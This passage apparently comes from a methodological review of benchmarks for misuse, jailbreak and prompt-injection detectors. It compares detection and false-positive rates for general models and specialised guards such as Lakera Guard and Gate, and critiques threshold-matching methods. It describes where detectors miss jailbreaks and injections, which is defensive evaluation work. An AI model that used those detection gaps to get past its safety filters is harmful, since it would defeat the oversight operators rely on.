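(The published table appears to have the two TPR headings the wrong way round. The order here follows the paper's breakdown by type of harm.)

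All six general models scored higher than all five specialised systems, and Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that general capability matters more than specialised training. The gap is clear for GPT-4, but the margin of error for Mistral Large, a general model, overlaps with those for two specialised systems, NeMo and Lakera Guard. NeMo is itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with a longer prompt.

The result also depends on what the score measures. A detector that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are built to find jailbreaks and attacks of similar form, and they lose almost a quarter of the available points for missing plain harmful requests that a target model might refuse anyway. LLM Guard caught more jailbreaks than DeepSeek V3 or Mistral Large and had a lower false positive rate than either. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a filter in real use has to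 handle every kind of misuse.

The study's false positive rate (FPR) leaves out benign requests phrased as jailbreaks, which some specialised systems flag regardless of content. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post on the study, gives the example of a request for a hot chocolate recipe. One commenter argued that flagging such prompts does little harm because ordinary users don't send them. The reply was that fiction writers sometimes do. If the commenter is right, an operator could accept a detector that recognises only the form of a jailbreak, provided the target model reliably refuses harmful requests that are stated plainly.

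General models also need tuning, though it is less visible. Changing the operating point of a model that answers only 0 or 1 means rewording its instruction, as with Fomin's judge. The same instruction also doesn't work on every model. Llama models failed to answer it more than half the time and were dropped from the study. GPT-4 may have had a slight advantage because it did the first round of labelling. Another commenter warned that prompted models often flag requests for far-fetched reasons, and that the benign prompts in BELLS, such as one about snake bites, are too easy to expose this problem.

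The other main objection was that having a model check its own prompts roughly doubles the computing bill, according to the same commenter. The researchers suggested having a smaller model check a larger one, for perhaps 10% more compute, but had not tested this. They had tested a vote among three models on 100 prompts, which raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94% but requires three calls per prompt.

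*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a follow-up with one author in common, narrows the original conclusion. It compared 33 systems from 17 developers. On plain harmful requests, the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B detected 94.9% with no false alarms in 0.19 seconds, while the best general model detected 93.5% in 0.72 seconds. The difference in detection was not statistically significant. On jailbreaks, general models had a median false positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for specialised detectors. The benign prompts in this test were harmless requests in jailbreak form, which Waibl and colleagues count as benign because they want to measure harmful intent. If any prompt in jailbreak form counted as an attack, many of those false alarms would be correct detections.

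Two specialised detectors caught more than 92% of prompt injections, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The general models' instructions were about harm and did not mention injection, so better wording might close some of that gap.

Changing the judging model can also move the operating point. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 15.9%, and GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% at 12.5%. If the scores for jailbreaks and harmless inputs follow bell curves of equal width, GPT-5.2 would have caught about 88% at GPT-5.4's FPR. Most of the drop in detection therefore seems to reflect a higher threshold for flagging inputs rather than a weaker ability to tell jailbreaks from harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a real improvement over 4.5, with an FPR of 14.4% instead of 25.6% and a detection rate one percentage point higher.

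### Comparing at the same false-positive rate

Goehausen and Sousa fault published comparisons because developers often tune a separate threshold for each dataset or don't disclose the operating point behind a score. The false positive rate was the measure they found least often in other developers' results. They evaluated their company's detector, Gate, on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks, using the same threshold throughout.

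| Threshold | TPR | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 with an FPR of at most 1% | 95.4% | 1.0% | 97.4% |
| Highest F1 with no limit | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.7% |

F1 is higher at the second threshold because about 73% of the prompts are attacks, a share implied by the paper's random-label test. With one attack per thousand prompts, F1 would be 0.16 at the first threshold and 0.05 at the second.

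To compare Gate with a competitor on a dataset, Gate's threshold is moved until its false positive rate (FPR) on that dataset equals the competitor's published FPR. The two F1 scores are then compared. Matching the FPR can change a result considerably. On ILION-Bench, a set of role-play prompts, Gate had an F1 of 74.6% at its usual threshold, compared with the 80.9% that another group had measured for Lakera Guard. But Lakera Guard's FPR there was 29.5%, and at that FPR Gate's F1 was 83.9%.

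The method is sound, but several choices favour Gate. Goehausen and Sousa pick the matched threshold on the same prompts they then score, which they acknowledge is double-dipping. They also trained Gate on other prompts from the same datasets, which leave-one-dataset-out testing would rule out. For competitors other than Lakera Guard, the main results table shows a matched comparison only if matching improves Gate's score. Lakera Guard had no published FPR on three datasets, so they set Gate's to 1%. Those three comparisons aren't matched, since Lakera Guard's rate could have been much higher or lower.

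Small datasets also limit how closely two detectors can be matched. On BIPIA, Goehausen and Sousa used 125 prompts in total to match Gate to a competitor with an FPR of 0.0%. Even if all 125 had been benign, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true FPR of up to 2.4%.

### What matching on one benign set leaves open

Detectors set to the same false positive rate (FPR) on one set of benign prompts may have different rates on another. Published figures for Lakera Guard, a commercial service, show how much the FPR can vary between sets.

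| Benign prompts | FPR of Lakera Guard | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 0.7% | Goehausen and Sousa |
| Plain questions in BELLS | 10.1% | Mariaccia and colleagues |
| Prompts with suspicious words (NotInject) | 12.4% | Goehausen and Sousa |
| ILION-Bench | 29.5% | Goehausen and Sousa |
| Harmless requests in jailbreak form | 81.9% | Waibl and colleagues |

Goehausen and Sousa took their figures from other groups' tests, and the service may have changed between those tests. Its developer advertises a false positive rate of 0.1% to 0.2%, measured on an internal benchmark and, according to Goehausen and Sousa, with settings tuned for each customer.

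Matching a rival to Lakera Guard at 0.7% on Deepset would show which detector caught more attacks at that setting, but not whether the rival flags 5% or 50% of prompts with suspicious words. Biswas matched three other detectors on Deepset and found gaps of this kind between them.

The choice of FPR also matters because the detector that leads at 5% can trail at 1%, as happens with MTK and the linear probe on Llama-3. AUROC doesn't show this reversal. Judges that answer 0 or 1 can't be adjusted to a chosen FPR, so the evaluator has to adjust the other detector to match the judge's FPR, even if no operator would accept that rate.

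Matching after the fact also assumes that an operator could have found the right threshold beforehand. A fairer test would set each detector's threshold on one sample of the operator's benign traffic, keep it fixed, and report both rates on a later sample. If the two detectors have different FPRs on that later sample, the difference is part of the result, because the operator would face it in use.
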